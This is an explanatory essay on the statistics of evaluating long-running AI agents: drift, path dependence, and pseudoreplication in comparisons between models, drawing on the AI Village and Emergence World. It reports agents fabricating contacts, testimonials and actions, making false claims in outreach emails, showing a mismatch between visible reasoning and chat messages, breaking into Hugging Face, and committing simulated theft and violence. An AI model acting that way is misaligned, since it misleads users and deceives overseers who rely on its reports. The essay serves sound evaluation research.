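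Analysing the purchasing agent's 24,000 actions individually would reveal little more about habits that last for weeks than analysing its 600 sessions. A longer record would help more, especially if it covered the agent's usual range of circumstances several times. If the office has a three-month budget cycle, six months of sessions provide only about two independent observations of any behaviour that depends on the budget.

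### Drift

Corrections for autocorrelation assume stationarity, meaning the probabilities governing the agent's behaviour don't change over time. The agent may have good and bad weeks, but it must keep returning to the same long-run average. If that average moves, the agent is drifting.

Suppose the purchasing agent overstated its savings in 3 of its first 300 sessions and 27 of its last 300. The overall rate is still 5%. This change produces a lag-one autocorrelation of only about 0.03, so the first-order correction would reduce the effective sample size from 600 sessions to about 560 and leave the interval almost unchanged. Yet the best forecast for next month is probably closer to 9%. The auditor could find this change by comparing the two halves of the record, but a change that began last week would be much harder to detect.

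A strong autocorrelation can be a sign of drift. Swihart and Slade warn that an animal that moves to a new range will fail their test, because the calculated centre of activity may lie between the old range and the new one. Waiting longer between fixes would not solve that problem.

Two 2026 studies examine drift in AI agents, but only one measured real models. The other, *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), simulated 847 workflows. It reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerated. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Rath modelled the systems on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. The results show what would follow from those assumptions, but even with very small p-values, they are not evidence of how fast deployed agents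 drift.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used real coding sessions, some of them thousands of steps long, to test whether a model keeps the cautious manner of a trained assistant during a long job. At chosen points they copied the session so far, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question didn't affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. One model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the real session. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

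In the main comparison, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. All 23 models read the same representative session, a Claude Code session of 9,643 steps. The researchers computed the confidence intervals across the 12 points at which they asked their questions, so the intervals describe only the uncertainty within that session. A Claude model had written the session, so most of the 23 were continuing another model's work. Ding and colleagues repeated the test on two further sessions with only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found gaps of 0.37 and 0.62 points, compared with 0.63 in the original.

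A larger part of the study covers 57 sessions from 29 donors. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.165 points when scored by the main judge, but it was positive with some of the five judge models and negative with others. With every judge, however, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 shifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

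The change was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and then declined slightly. This pattern differs from the acceleration in Rath's simulation, although the two studies measure different things. Rath's use of an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline may also be a problem, since some models in *ContextEcho* had changed almost immediately. Compaction, in which the harness shortens the conversation to free up space, changed the gap by an average of only 0.03 points over 169 occasions.

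The exact history of a session seemed to matter little. Ding and colleagues found similar shifts when they shuffled the session or substituted an unrelated one, and a short reminder of how an assistant should answer removed most of the effect. Both results suggest that fresh copies given similar work would shift similarly. But the questions measured conversational manner, and habits such as overstating savings may depend much more on what happened to a particular agent.

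### Path dependence

Behaviour is path-dependent when early events settle how the agent acts from then on. For example, the purchasing agent's notes might begin with two sample reports, one accurate and one inflated. The agent writes each new report by imitating one picked at random from the notes, then adds the new report to them. If the first new report is inflated, the next has a two-thirds chance of being inflated too.

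Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The share of inflated reports eventually settles near one value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. One copy might settle at 12% and another at 85%, even though both started with the same model, instructions and notes.

We could not detect this from one copy's record. Given the copy's final rate, its reports behave exactly like independent tosses of a biased coin, so the estimated autocorrelation would be close to zero and the rate would look stable. The ordinary interval would be about right for predicting the same copy's next 600 sessions, but it would be useless for predicting a fresh copy because the intraclass correlation is 1/3.

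### One long run or several

Statisticians had a similar dispute in 1992 about Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulations that estimate averages by moving randomly from one possible state of a system to another. Geyer argued for putting all the computing time into one long run, on the grounds that one run is enough if it is long enough and that several don't help if they are too short.

Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, gave a counterexample by simulating a grid of 10,000 tiny magnets, each of which tends to point the same way as its neighbours. They measured how closely neighbours agreed in two runs, one starting with the magnets pointing in random directions and the other with all of them aligned. After 2,000 steps both runs looked settled, but at different levels of agreement. Neither run alone revealed the problem.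 The first run had also looked settled after about 300 steps, but later steps showed that it wasn't.

The simplest way to go wrong is to study an agent that has two modes and rarely switches between them. Suppose an agent has an honest mode and a dishonest one, and the chance of switching is 1 in 10,000 per session. About 94% of records with 600 sessions would then contain no switch. In those records, every estimate of the agent's rate, autocorrelation and effective sample size would describe only the mode in which it started. Longer blocks or a better choice of window can't add information about a mode that the agent never entered.

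Gelman and Rubin recommend several runs from widely different starting points. The researcher discards the first half of each run and compares the variance between the runs' averages with the variance within runs. In *Revisiting the Gelman–Rubin Diagnostic*, Vats and Knudson later developed a version that works with a single run. It helps researchers decide when to stop a simulation, but with one run it still relies on the states that the run has visited.

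Geyer accepted that disagreement between runs is a warning, but thought that agreement shouldn't reassure anyone. One of his examples is a distribution shaped like a witch's hat, with a broad flat brim and a narrow peak. Many short runs can all miss the peak and agree on the same wrong answer. Similarly, ten fresh copies of an agent might all behave well for a week if problems start only once their notes outgrow the context window.

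Geyer then found a mistake in his own simulation of an example from another of his opponents' papers, *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* (1992). He had entered the wrong starting assumptions, so the simulation had no stable distribution to reach. A run of a million steps showed no sign of the problem. In a note added before publication, he wrote that a different starting point might have exposed it, though perhaps only to someone looking for it.

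The case for one long run is weaker for agents than for simulations. Statisticians design their simulations so that a run can eventually reach every relevant state and its long-run average doesn't depend on where it began. Nothing guarantees this for an agent that writes its own notes, and the first few reports of the imaginary agent that imitates its earlier reports would always influence it. Restarting it from the original notes would expose this. The standard error for the average copy would be 29 percentage points with one copy run for 600 sessions and 9 points with ten copies run for 60 sessions each, but the shorter runs would end before a habit that takes 100 sessions could develop.

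## Field reports from long-running agents

Much of the evidence about agent habits that take weeks to develop comes from people who watch agents work without controlling the conditions. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, has recorded agents this way in its AI Village since April 2025. Other field reports come from developers who run one agent and describe what it did.

### The AI Village

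From April to December 2025, the organisers ran 19 models and set them 16 goals, including holding a public event, selling merchandise and reducing global poverty. According to Tekofsky, each goal took 20 to 80 hours. Each model ran as one persistent agent, and all the agents shared a group chat. Viewers could also post there until the organisers closed the chat to them partway through the merchandise contest.

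According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (2026), after every 40 actions the harness encourages an agent to write down whatever it chooses to remember. The harness then starts a new session, and every later prompt includes the agent's notes. When the notes become too long, the agent has to condense them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next.

The Village has since grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026). AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026) lists 31 agents, about 37,000 computer sessions and 1.14 million turns. A few agents can account for much of such a record. AI Digest's profile page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists 10,281 computer sessions and 358,414 actions for that agent alone.

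Some of the findings read like descriptions of character. Gemini 2.5 Pro believed for two weeks that it was trapped by a broken computer, when it was actually misclicking, and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". (An agent "believes" a claim here if it keeps making the claim in its messages and notes, and acts on it.) While working on organising an event, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. The other agents believed the list was real and spent more than eight hours searching for it.

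Tekofsky sometimes describes such habits as traits of a whole model family, saying, for example, that Gemini agents catastrophise. But Tekofsky also calls the Village's findings existence proofs, and warns that with only one agent per model, a habit may come from the agent's history rather than its model.

### From misclicks to a belief

The misclicks show how the effects of a model's weaknesses and an agent's history can become hard to separate. Tekofsky, in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (2025), describes how the agents' notes reinforce themselves. Gemini sees the interface errors it has already logged in every prompt, so it tends to blame the interface again when another click fails. In Tekofsky's illustration, an agent with 37 such entries takes its next misclick for interface error number 38. If someone then explains that the interface is fine, the notes gain one line saying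 so but still contain 38 that contradict it. The agent may drop the correction the next time it shortens its notes.

The group chat made this worse. Gemini's reports led other agents to doubt their own computers, and their doubts then looked like independent confirmation.

The misclicking probably comes from the model. Binksmith says the organisers give Gemini agents extra reminders about clicking because the agents kept making the same mistakes. The sense of being trapped is harder to explain. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026), found a similar feeling of persecution in Gemini 3 Pro, a different model with its own notes. But Gemini 3 Pro had joined a chat in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had been complaining about bugs for months, so it may have picked up the feeling there. Tekofsky, writing in the same month, describes Gemini 3 Pro somewhat differently,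 saying that it persists through setbacks without expressing distress.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief later came back. In December 2025 the Village's director told the agents that most of the bugs were their own mistakes, and Gemini recorded that its whole framework had been wrong. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that by June 2026 it had spent weeks convinced that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. The organisers asked the other agents to help, and AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026) reports that they talked it out of the idea in nine minutes and that the correction was still in its memory a week later. Gemini then went back to blaming bugs for its misclicks. The relapse is good evidence that this agent is prone to such beliefs, but much weaker evidence that a newly started Gemini would be.

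The Village has run one pair of agents on the same model. Binksmith describes a second Claude Opus 4.5 that worked in a different harness for four months. The organisers noticed no major difference in competence, which is weak evidence that the harness had little effect on it. However, they did not compare the two agents' beliefs or honesty, and one pair provides little evidence about how much copies vary.

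### What the 64 cases are a fraction of

The organisers also reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. In 64 cases (about 0.06%), an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting fake web addresses or actions it had never taken.

The probability that an agent will fabricate when it has a reason to could be much higher than that figure, because an agent that is scrolling down a page usually has nothing to fabricate. If only one summary in 100 came when the agent lacked something it was supposed to report, it fabricated in 64 of 1,090 opportunities, or about 6%. If it was one in 1,000, the rate would be 59%. Nobody has counted the opportunities, so the review is compatible with either rate.

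The number of agents behind the cases also matters. Tekofsky's year-end report doesn't break the total down by agent, so there could be three or four cases from each of the 19 agents, or 60 from one agent that kept reusing a fake link. Some agents also had much more time to produce cases than others. Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers* (2025) covers the first 24 weeks, when 12 agents ran for between 2 and 286 hours each. Four of them ran for more than 200 hours and the other eight for 50 or less, so a count across the whole Village mostly describes those four, which account for at least two-thirds of the total hours.

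The count also depends on how hard people look. In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the team had not noticed any agent state an intention to lie and then lie. The review that found 64 cases came out less than three months later, and many of them presumably date from before November.

Agents made many false statements without stating any intention to deceive. In two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained false claims. Tekofsky found no plan to deceive in their reasoning. After the charity Heifer International declined to use the agents' tool for checking eligibility for benefits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, this grew into a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. The emails about Heifer are therefore not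 independent observations of dishonesty. But the same agents also invented users and testimonials when they promoted a puzzle game, without a misleading message from Sonnet 4.5 prompting them.

Even a stated intention may not be the agent's own. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate, smaller model writes the visible reasoning of the Gemini agents. In one contest, Gemini's visible reasoning contained insults about the agents that were ahead, while its chat messages to them were congratulatory. If they are right about the separate model, the visible reasoning could include an intention that the main model never had, or omit one that it did have.

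### The same fundraiser a year later

The organisers' first goal in 2025 was a charity fundraiser, which brought in about $2,000. They repeated it in 2026 with much more capable models and a similar number of hours, and the agents raised $510.

AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to the audience. Viewers had given most of the money in 2025, and fewer people followed the second attempt. In 2025 viewers could also write in the chat and help agents that got stuck. By the second attempt, an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents had just spent a week interacting with agents from outside the Village, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Kozobarich describes two more obstacles in what appears to be the same fundraiser. The agents had rules against contacting strangers, and they put more effort into proving that the donation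 could be trusted than into finding donors.

With so many changes at once, the two totals can't show whether the newer models are better or worse at raising money. Even a perfectly matched comparison would have had only one fundraiser on each side, with no way to tell how much the total varies between attempts. The organisers don't claim otherwise. They compare their work to anthropology, and note that they can't repeat the first AI-run fundraiser because the world has changed since then. The result does count against the idea that more capable agents will always raise more.

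### One agent over 23 days

*Springdrift* is closer to a medical case report. Its author, Seamus Brady, searched the 494 entries in one agent's narrative log for diagnostic keywords, found 98 matches, and chose five episodes to describe. In one, the agent noticed that a subagent's requests for human input were reaching it as though its operator had typed them. A subagent could therefore impersonate the operator. The flaw was real, and a safer mechanism replaced the tool that caused it.

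This is good evidence that an agent can find a security flaw in its own software, but it doesn't show how often the agent's diagnoses were right. Brady selected the five episodes as illustrations and didn't rigorously check the agent's accuracy, so the other 93 entries could include many false alarms.

Brady also names a feature of the system that made each episode possible, such as memory that lasts across sessions. This is hard to doubt for the episode in which the agent answered an email by referring to a web conversation from that morning, since it must have had some record of the conversation. The case of the security flaw is less clear, because a fresh agent with access to the same logs might have found the flaw too. Brady did not remove features one at a time to find out. It is also hard to credit the episodes to a particular model, because the agent used seven models in 23 days.

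### What a single case can establish

A well-documented case proves that a behaviour can occur with that model, harness and history, which refutes any claim that it never occurs. For example, o3's contact list refutes the claim that agents in the Village never invent resources, however many other agents are honest.

One case is enough for this purpose, but it has to be real. AI Digest warns researchers that agents sometimes misreport events, and advises them to check the screenshots. Human observers make mistakes too. Tekofsky describes a spreadsheet that the agents could not find and that the organisers assumed was another hallucination. The spreadsheet did exist, but o3 had left the file unnamed. In a later account of what seems to be the same incident, Kozobarich says that the agents hallucinated the document.

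Field reports can't be used to estimate rates of behavior, partly because observers choose what to report after seeing it. Suppose someone watching the Village could notice 50 striking habits, and any given agent has a 1% chance of developing each one. Nineteen agents would then show about nine or ten such habits between them. Each habit would look like a trait of the agent's model, although 99 of 100 copies of that model would not have it.

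It is also hard to tell from a single episode what caused an agent's behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro's distress may have come from losing human help, since it began after the organisers closed the chat to viewers. It may also have come from the large amount of clicking needed to set up an online shop, which the agent was attempting at the time, or from the errors building up in its notes.

Ranking models requires fair comparisons, which field reports rarely offer. Tekofsky names Gemini 2.5 Pro the Village's most honest agent so far, partly because the seven outreach emails it wrote were truthful. The Claude agents sent dozens, and when they promoted the puzzle game, most of them began to drift from the facts only after about five to ten emails. Seven emails may have been too few for Gemini to go wrong. The task also matters. In *When Agents Lie*, an experiment with three models and six games, the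 same model ranged from perfect honesty to almost always breaking its announced plans, depending on the game.

Field reports are more useful as a source of hypotheses. In a contest to win as many games as possible, the Village's agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied their choices. When the organisers reran the contest without shared information, the agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first. The organisers also have some evidence on o3 with an empty memory. When asked to open a Twitter account, it invented a placeholder name and password, and when asked for a personal website, it invented a person. This suggests that o3 can make things up without a long history, although it may only forget that it made them up after a longer run.

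In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* notes that most of those agents had impossible tasks, while the Village's agents have not resorted to desperate strategies even when told to reduce global poverty. It suggests this is because nobody rewards or selects the Village's agents for success. An experiment could test this by varying the rewards and keeping the tasks the same. The experiment would also need a systematic search for desperate strategies, since the team had noticed no stated intentions to lie before the review found 64.

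### Behaviours that short tests miss

The strongest reason to collect field reports is that some behaviours appear only after an agent has run for a long time. In the Village, a 40-action test would usually end before the agent wrote its first memory entry. Such a test could not show an agent forming a belief that depends on dozens of logged errors, or treating a placeholder as fact after shortening its notes. Kozobarich observes that agents often catch mistakes within a session by checking their action logs. After several rounds of summarising, however, only the conclusion remains in the agent's notes.

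Few test designers would have thought of this example from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It noticed that agents on an outside social network were repeating themselves, and it noted which threads to avoid. When it later shortened its memory, it rewrote this sensible note as a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

For some decisions, it is enough to know that a behaviour can occur. After the Claude agents' email campaigns, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited messages and later began to review each request to contact someone new. They could make these decisions without knowing how many other copies of Claude would have sent the same emails.

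## Pseudoreplication in comparisons between agents

Choosing between two models requires some idea of how other copies of each would behave. Suppose an office tries out two purchasing agents for six months, one running on model A and the other on model B. The model A agent overstates its savings in 24 of 600 sessions (4%), and the model B agent does so in 48 of 600 (8%). The usual test for a difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.004, and the office concludes that model B is less honest.

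The test compared only two agents. Two copies of model A might also have settled at 4% and 8%, because their notes and early mistakes would have differed, and the p-value doesn't account for this. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) introduced the term pseudoreplication for testing the effect of a treatment when only one unit received each treatment, or when the units were not independent. The treatment is whatever the comparison varies, which here is the model.

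### Leaf bags and long logs

In Hurlbert's main example, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates 1 metre and 10 metres down in a lake. The ecologist fills 16 nylon bags with leaves, places eight together at one spot at each depth, and measures how much leaf matter is lost after a month. A significant difference would be evidence only that leaves decompose at different rates at those two spots, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To compare the depths, the ecologist has to spread the bags over several randomly chosen spots at each depth. The spots are then the units, and Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments.

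The office's comparison has two agents, which correspond to the spots, and 600 sessions per agent, which correspond to the bags.

More data from the same units makes the error more likely. Hurlbert imagines a field whose two halves average 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that doesn't affect beetles, then tests for a difference between the halves. With 30 samples from each half, the researcher finds a significant difference 16% of the time. With 300, this rises to about 86%, because larger samples are more likely to reveal the difference that existed before the spraying. If the researcher instead sprays small plots chosen at random across the whole field, the false alarm rate stays at 5%, however many plots there are.

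This matters a great deal for agents because they produce long logs. Suppose two copies of the same model have long-run rates of 4% and 6%. The test would find a significant difference about 36% of the time with 600 independent sessions from each copy, and more than 99% of the time with 5,000. Anyone who had given the two copies different instructions would then attribute the difference to the instructions.

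### Simple, temporal and sacrificial forms

The leaf bags are a case of simple pseudoreplication, in which a researcher takes many samples from one unit per treatment and counts the samples as units. Temporal pseudoreplication is the same mistake with samples from successive dates, and it is usually worse because those samples are autocorrelated. A comparison of two agents that counts sessions as units is normally temporal pseudoreplication.

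In sacrificial pseudoreplication, the experiment has several units per treatment, but the researcher pools their data and loses the information about how much they differ. Hurlbert invents a study of whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, with four plots, two of them fenced against foxes. Males make up 63% and 56% of the captured voles in the two plots under one treatment, and 60% and 43% in the two under the other. Pooling the voles within each treatment gives 61% and 44%, a significant difference in a chi-square test. But 227 of the 303 voles came from the plot where 43% were male, so that plot produces nearly the whole result. If each plot counts once, the averages are 59.5% and 51.5%, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.48.

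If an office gave two of its four agents an honesty instruction and pooled their logs, one busy agent with an unusual habit could likewise decide the outcome. Some researchers first test whether the units within a treatment differ and pool them only if they detect no difference. Hurlbert rejects this as well, because two real plots always differ somewhat, and failing to detect the difference mainly reflects a small sample.

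He also describes an implicit form, in which researchers run no test but show a separate confidence interval for each treatment and discuss the difference between treatments as if they had tested it. A chart of two models' misconduct rates can lead readers to make the same mistake if each error bar is based on the sessions of one agent.

Using several units per treatment is not enough if those units can affect each other. One of Hurlbert's diagrams could represent two sets of four aquaria, each set with its own shared water supply. A disease in one tank could reach the other three in its set but none in the other set, and its effect would then be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*, describe a less obvious case. A researcher keeps 20 female rodents in separate cages and gives half of them feed containing a compound that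 may start their breeding season. A female in heat releases airborne signals that can bring others into heat, so all 20 results may depend on one animal. Agents that share a group chat can affect each other in a similar way.

### Surveys of published experiments

Hurlbert looked for pseudoreplication in 176 ecological field experiments published since 1960 and found it in 48 of them, or 27%. By his definition, only studies that use statistical tests can contain the error. Of the 101 experiments that used them, 48% contained it.

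The share was 26% in studies of freshwater plankton, 57% for small mammals and 62% for seabed animals and plants, again counting only studies with tests. Hurlbert links such differences to logistics, since plankton experiments are the easiest to replicate and small-mammal experiments are among the hardest. Even R. A. Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, made the mistake in 1923, when he tested the effect of manure on potatoes in a field where only one half was manured, so ignorance is not the only cause.

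Heffner and colleagues repeated the survey with 1991 and 1992 issues of the same journals. Of 119 field experiments with statistical tests, 14 (12%) contained pseudoreplication, or 17 (14%) counting doubtful cases. Most cases were simple pseudoreplication, and none was sacrificial.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Heffner and colleagues put the rate of pseudoreplication at 29% on first reading. They lowered it to 12% after writing to the researchers concerned, partly because some papers had described their designs unclearly. Hurlbert mentions no such correspondence, so 29% may be the fairer figure to compare with his 48%.

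### Oksanen's objection and two exceptions

Replication may be impossible for very large systems, such as lakes. The ecologist L. Oksanen argued in 2001 that the word "pseudoreplication" unfairly stigmatises a reasonable way of testing predictions about such systems. In his view, an experiment that tests a theory's prediction needs no replication unless the predicted effect is so weak that background noise could explain the result. Experimenters normally need only choose two systems and decide at random which one gets the treatment. Other researchers can repeat the experiment later, and a meta-analysis can supply the replication by combining the results of many studies.

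In *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (2004), Hurlbert replied that he had never objected to unreplicated experiments. His 1984 paper praises researchers who cleared a forest watershed at Hubbard Brook and fertilised whole lakes in Canada. They showed large effects convincingly with one unit per treatment and few statistical tests. He objects to using significance tests on such experiments, because any two lakes differ. With enough measurements, a test will nearly always find a significant difference between them. Even if the treatment does nothing, that difference will be in the predicted direction half the time, so the test has about a 50% chance of appearing to confirm the theory, compared with 2.5% for a proper test at the 5% level.

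Hurlbert also doubts, less convincingly, that a meta-analysis can yield reliable conclusions from a collection of noisy experiments. Suppose six laboratories each run one agent on model A and one on model B, decide by coin toss which machine gets which model, and count each pair as a single comparison. Together they have run a randomised block design, which Hurlbert recommends. If model B did worse in all six pairs, a sign test would give a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03. A meta-analysis could still mislead, because laboratories may publish only the pairs with striking results.

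Hurlbert conceded that the abstract of his 1984 paper wrongly implies that any test without replication is invalid, and he named two exceptions. The first is a treatment that varies by degree. A farmer can put a different amount of fertiliser on each of ten plots and fit a straight line to the yields. The scatter of the yields around the line provides an estimate of the noise, which the farmer can use to test whether the slope differs from zero. If the true relationship is curved, the noise estimate will tend to be too large, which makes the test cautious. A researcher could do the same with ten agents, each with a different memory limit.

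The second exception is an experiment that combines two treatments, with one unit for each combination. Suppose a researcher runs three models in each of four harnesses, using 12 agents. If the true differences between models are the same in every harness, any departure from that pattern is noise, and the researcher can use it to judge whether the observed differences between models are larger than chance would produce. If the true differences vary by harness, the noise estimate is again too large, and the test errs toward finding no difference between models. Neither exception applies to the office with one agent on model A and one on model B.

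### A dispute about independence

In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* (2009), Schank and Koehnle challenged the concept of pseudoreplication. They accepted that it had raised important concerns about experimental design but considered it a doctrine that had received very little critical analysis. They used simulations to argue, among other things, that averaging the measurements within each unit reduces statistical power.

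Several researchers responded in the same journal, including Freeberg and Lucas in *Pseudoreplication is (still) a problem*. In *An Ancient Black Art*, Koehnle and Schank (2009) replied to the commentators that Hurlbert's advice can itself lead to problems in design and analysis, and that he had misunderstood statistical independence. They argued that the size of one fish caught in a pond provides no information about the size of the other fish, so the measurements are independent.

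Hurlbert (2010), in *Pseudoreplication capstone*, answered that independence depends on the hypothesis as well as the data. Random samples of insects from two plots are independent for testing whether the plots differ. If one plot was treated with a herbicide, the same samples are not independent for testing whether the herbicide has an effect, because all the samples from a plot share whatever else is peculiar to it. The same is true of fish in a pond and of the purchasing agents, whose sessions might be independent for comparing the two agents but not for comparing the two models.

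Hurlbert's reply on averaging is also sound. If only the treatment effect matters, a test on the unit averages gives the same p-value as a nested analysis of variance on all the individual measurements. The match is exact only when every unit has the same number of measurements. Averaging loses no power, because the extra power of a test that ignores the units is spurious.

Hurlbert sent his list of 12 corrections to everyone involved and to two professional statisticians. Freeberg, Lucas, a third commentator and the statisticians found no errors in the list. Koehnle and Schank replied that they saw no error on their part.

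### Measuring the dependence between copies

Coss (2009), in *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses*, broadly sided with the critics, arguing that Hurlbert's claims about lost independence need empirical confirmation. This is a fair demand, and researchers can meet it more easily with AI agents than with ponds, because they can make as many identical copies of an agent as they can pay for.

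In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) ran groups of eight copies of one Qwen model. In one scenario, the copies had to divide a $10 million community grant. Half received a private brief favouring one set of priorities, and the other half received a brief favouring another. They then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy answered a ten-question personality test unrelated to the grant. The scores of the copies that talked moved by an average of 1.68 points, summed over five traits, compared with 0.76 points for copies that received the briefs but didn't talk. A second scenario gave almost the same gap. Zheng and colleagues counted each group of eight as one observation, and comparing eight groups with five gave p-values of 0.0008 and 0.004.

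They conclude that a population of interacting agents is one replicate, however many agents it contains. Their data support a weaker conclusion. In another condition, copies wrote the same amount of text alone, and their scores moved by about 1.45 points. Most of the shift therefore doesn't require social interaction, and chance could explain the rest. A shift in the average also doesn't show that the copies depend on each other, because copies that all move by roughly the same amount for the same reason may still vary independently around the new average.

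The intraclass correlation within groups, a more direct measure, ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At the top of that range, eight copies provide about as much information as four independent ones. These figures come from a questionnaire given after 30 short rounds, and agents that share a world for weeks could become much more alike.

Zheng and colleagues report that agents predicted their own side's choices better than the other side's, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. They calculated it by treating 64 agents as independent, but the agents came from only eight groups. With eight groups, a one-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 1/256, or about 0.004.

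### What survives

The critics are right that a shared tank, room or chat doesn't prove that units depend on each other, and that editors can apply the label "pseudoreplication" too mechanically. With several units per treatment, researchers can measure how much the units differ and may find that the difference is small. But they can't measure this with only one unit per treatment, so a lack of evidence for dependence doesn't justify testing the samples as if they were independent.

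Hurlbert's central rule therefore still holds: the hypothesis determines the unit, and a test needs an estimate of how much units vary under the same treatment. AI researchers already apply this rule on a smaller scale. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studies how training on bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely. The main comparisons use 50 answers to each of eight questions, plus answers to a wider set. Nadaf treats the question as the unit because answers to the same question are correlated. All the measurements come from one model, though, so the sample size would be one for a claim about language models in general, where the model is the unit.

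### Five worlds of ten agents

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compared models by giving them small societies to run. Their company, Emergence AI, built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where ten agents talk, write, trade, propose laws and vote on them. Each agent has a lasting memory and a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator. Agents need credits to recharge their energy, and they die if it runs out. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the agents have tools for all three.

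The researchers ran five worlds for 15 days. Four had a single model each, and the fifth had a mixture. The table gives the main outcomes.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout the 15 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all lost within four days | Rose rapidly |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

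The study's sample size could be 70,489 actions, 50 agents, or five worlds. For a comparison of Claude with Grok, the sample is one world on each side.

One reason is that Akkil and colleagues assigned models to whole worlds in these two conditions, so the ten Grok agents are like eight leaf bags at one spot. Another is that the agents affected each other. In the Grok world, the agent Blackbox punched Anchor, who hit back in the same minute. About an hour later Flora threatened Anchor and then stole from it, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. If Blackbox had not thrown the first punch, there might have been far fewer punches afterwards. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes how a small early change can spread because one agent's output becomes another's message or memory.

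A test that treats each agent as a separate unit would not account for agents influencing one another. If all ten Grok agents committed at least one crime and none of the ten Claude agents did, a permutation test on the 20 agents would give a p-value of about 1 in 92,000. The p-value would be the same if a single fight had set off all the other crimes.

Akkil and colleagues emphasise that the worlds started under identical conditions. Hurlbert calls a similar argument about experimental tanks a red herring, because tanks that start alike can diverge. He quotes the ecologist Whittaker, who set up aquaria under supposedly identical conditions and found that early differences between them usually grew. Akkil and colleagues also report that small differences within their worlds on the first day had become large by the second week. When a system amplifies small differences, one run is weaker evidence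 of how another would turn out.

Running the worlds at the same time, with the same weather and news, was good design because outside events affected all of them equally. But all ten Grok agents depended on one company's service, so an outage there would have affected only their world.

### Actions and agents in the mixed world

The mixed world looks more promising because it puts several models under the same conditions. Two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Akkil and colleagues counted 237 violations and attributed 216 of them (91%) to two of the three Gemini agents.

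The three Gemini agents broke the rules at very different rates. Flora committed 114 violations (7.8% of its actions), Mira 102 (3.1%) and Anchor 3 (0.6%). Anchor's rate was lower than that of Blackbox (1.4%), which ran on Grok, or Horizon (2.0%), which ran on GPT-5-mini.

The three also had different roles. Flora was to control the flow of resources and could use them to "destabilize rivals". Mira was to run social experiments on the other agents. Anchor's role description recommended physical confrontations, yet Anchor committed the fewest violations of the three. With one agent per role, the data can't separate the effects of role, history and chance.

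The table compares the Gemini agents with the three Grok agents in two ways.

| Unit | Gemini | Grok | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 219 violations in about 5,200 actions | 10 violations in 2,277 actions | Less than one in a trillion |
| Agent | 7.8%, 3.1%, 0.6% | 1.4%, 0.2%, 0.0% | 0.20 |

The p-value for agents comes from a permutation test. There are 20 ways to divide six agents into two groups of three, and four of them produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Even if every Gemini agent had been worse than every Grok agent, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.10.

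The margins of error differ just as much. The Gemini rate is 4.2% plus or minus about half a percentage point if each action is treated as an independent observation, and 3.8% plus or minus 9 points if each agent is. Only the second margin is relevant to how a fourth Gemini agent would behave.

A different grouping makes the per-agent result look stronger. If we compare the three Gemini agents with all seven others, only 3 of the 120 possible choices of three agents give a difference at least as large, for a p-value of 0.025. This calculation assumes that any three agents were equally likely to receive the Gemini model. We would also think to make this comparison only after seeing the results, and the data come from a single world in which the agents did not act independently.

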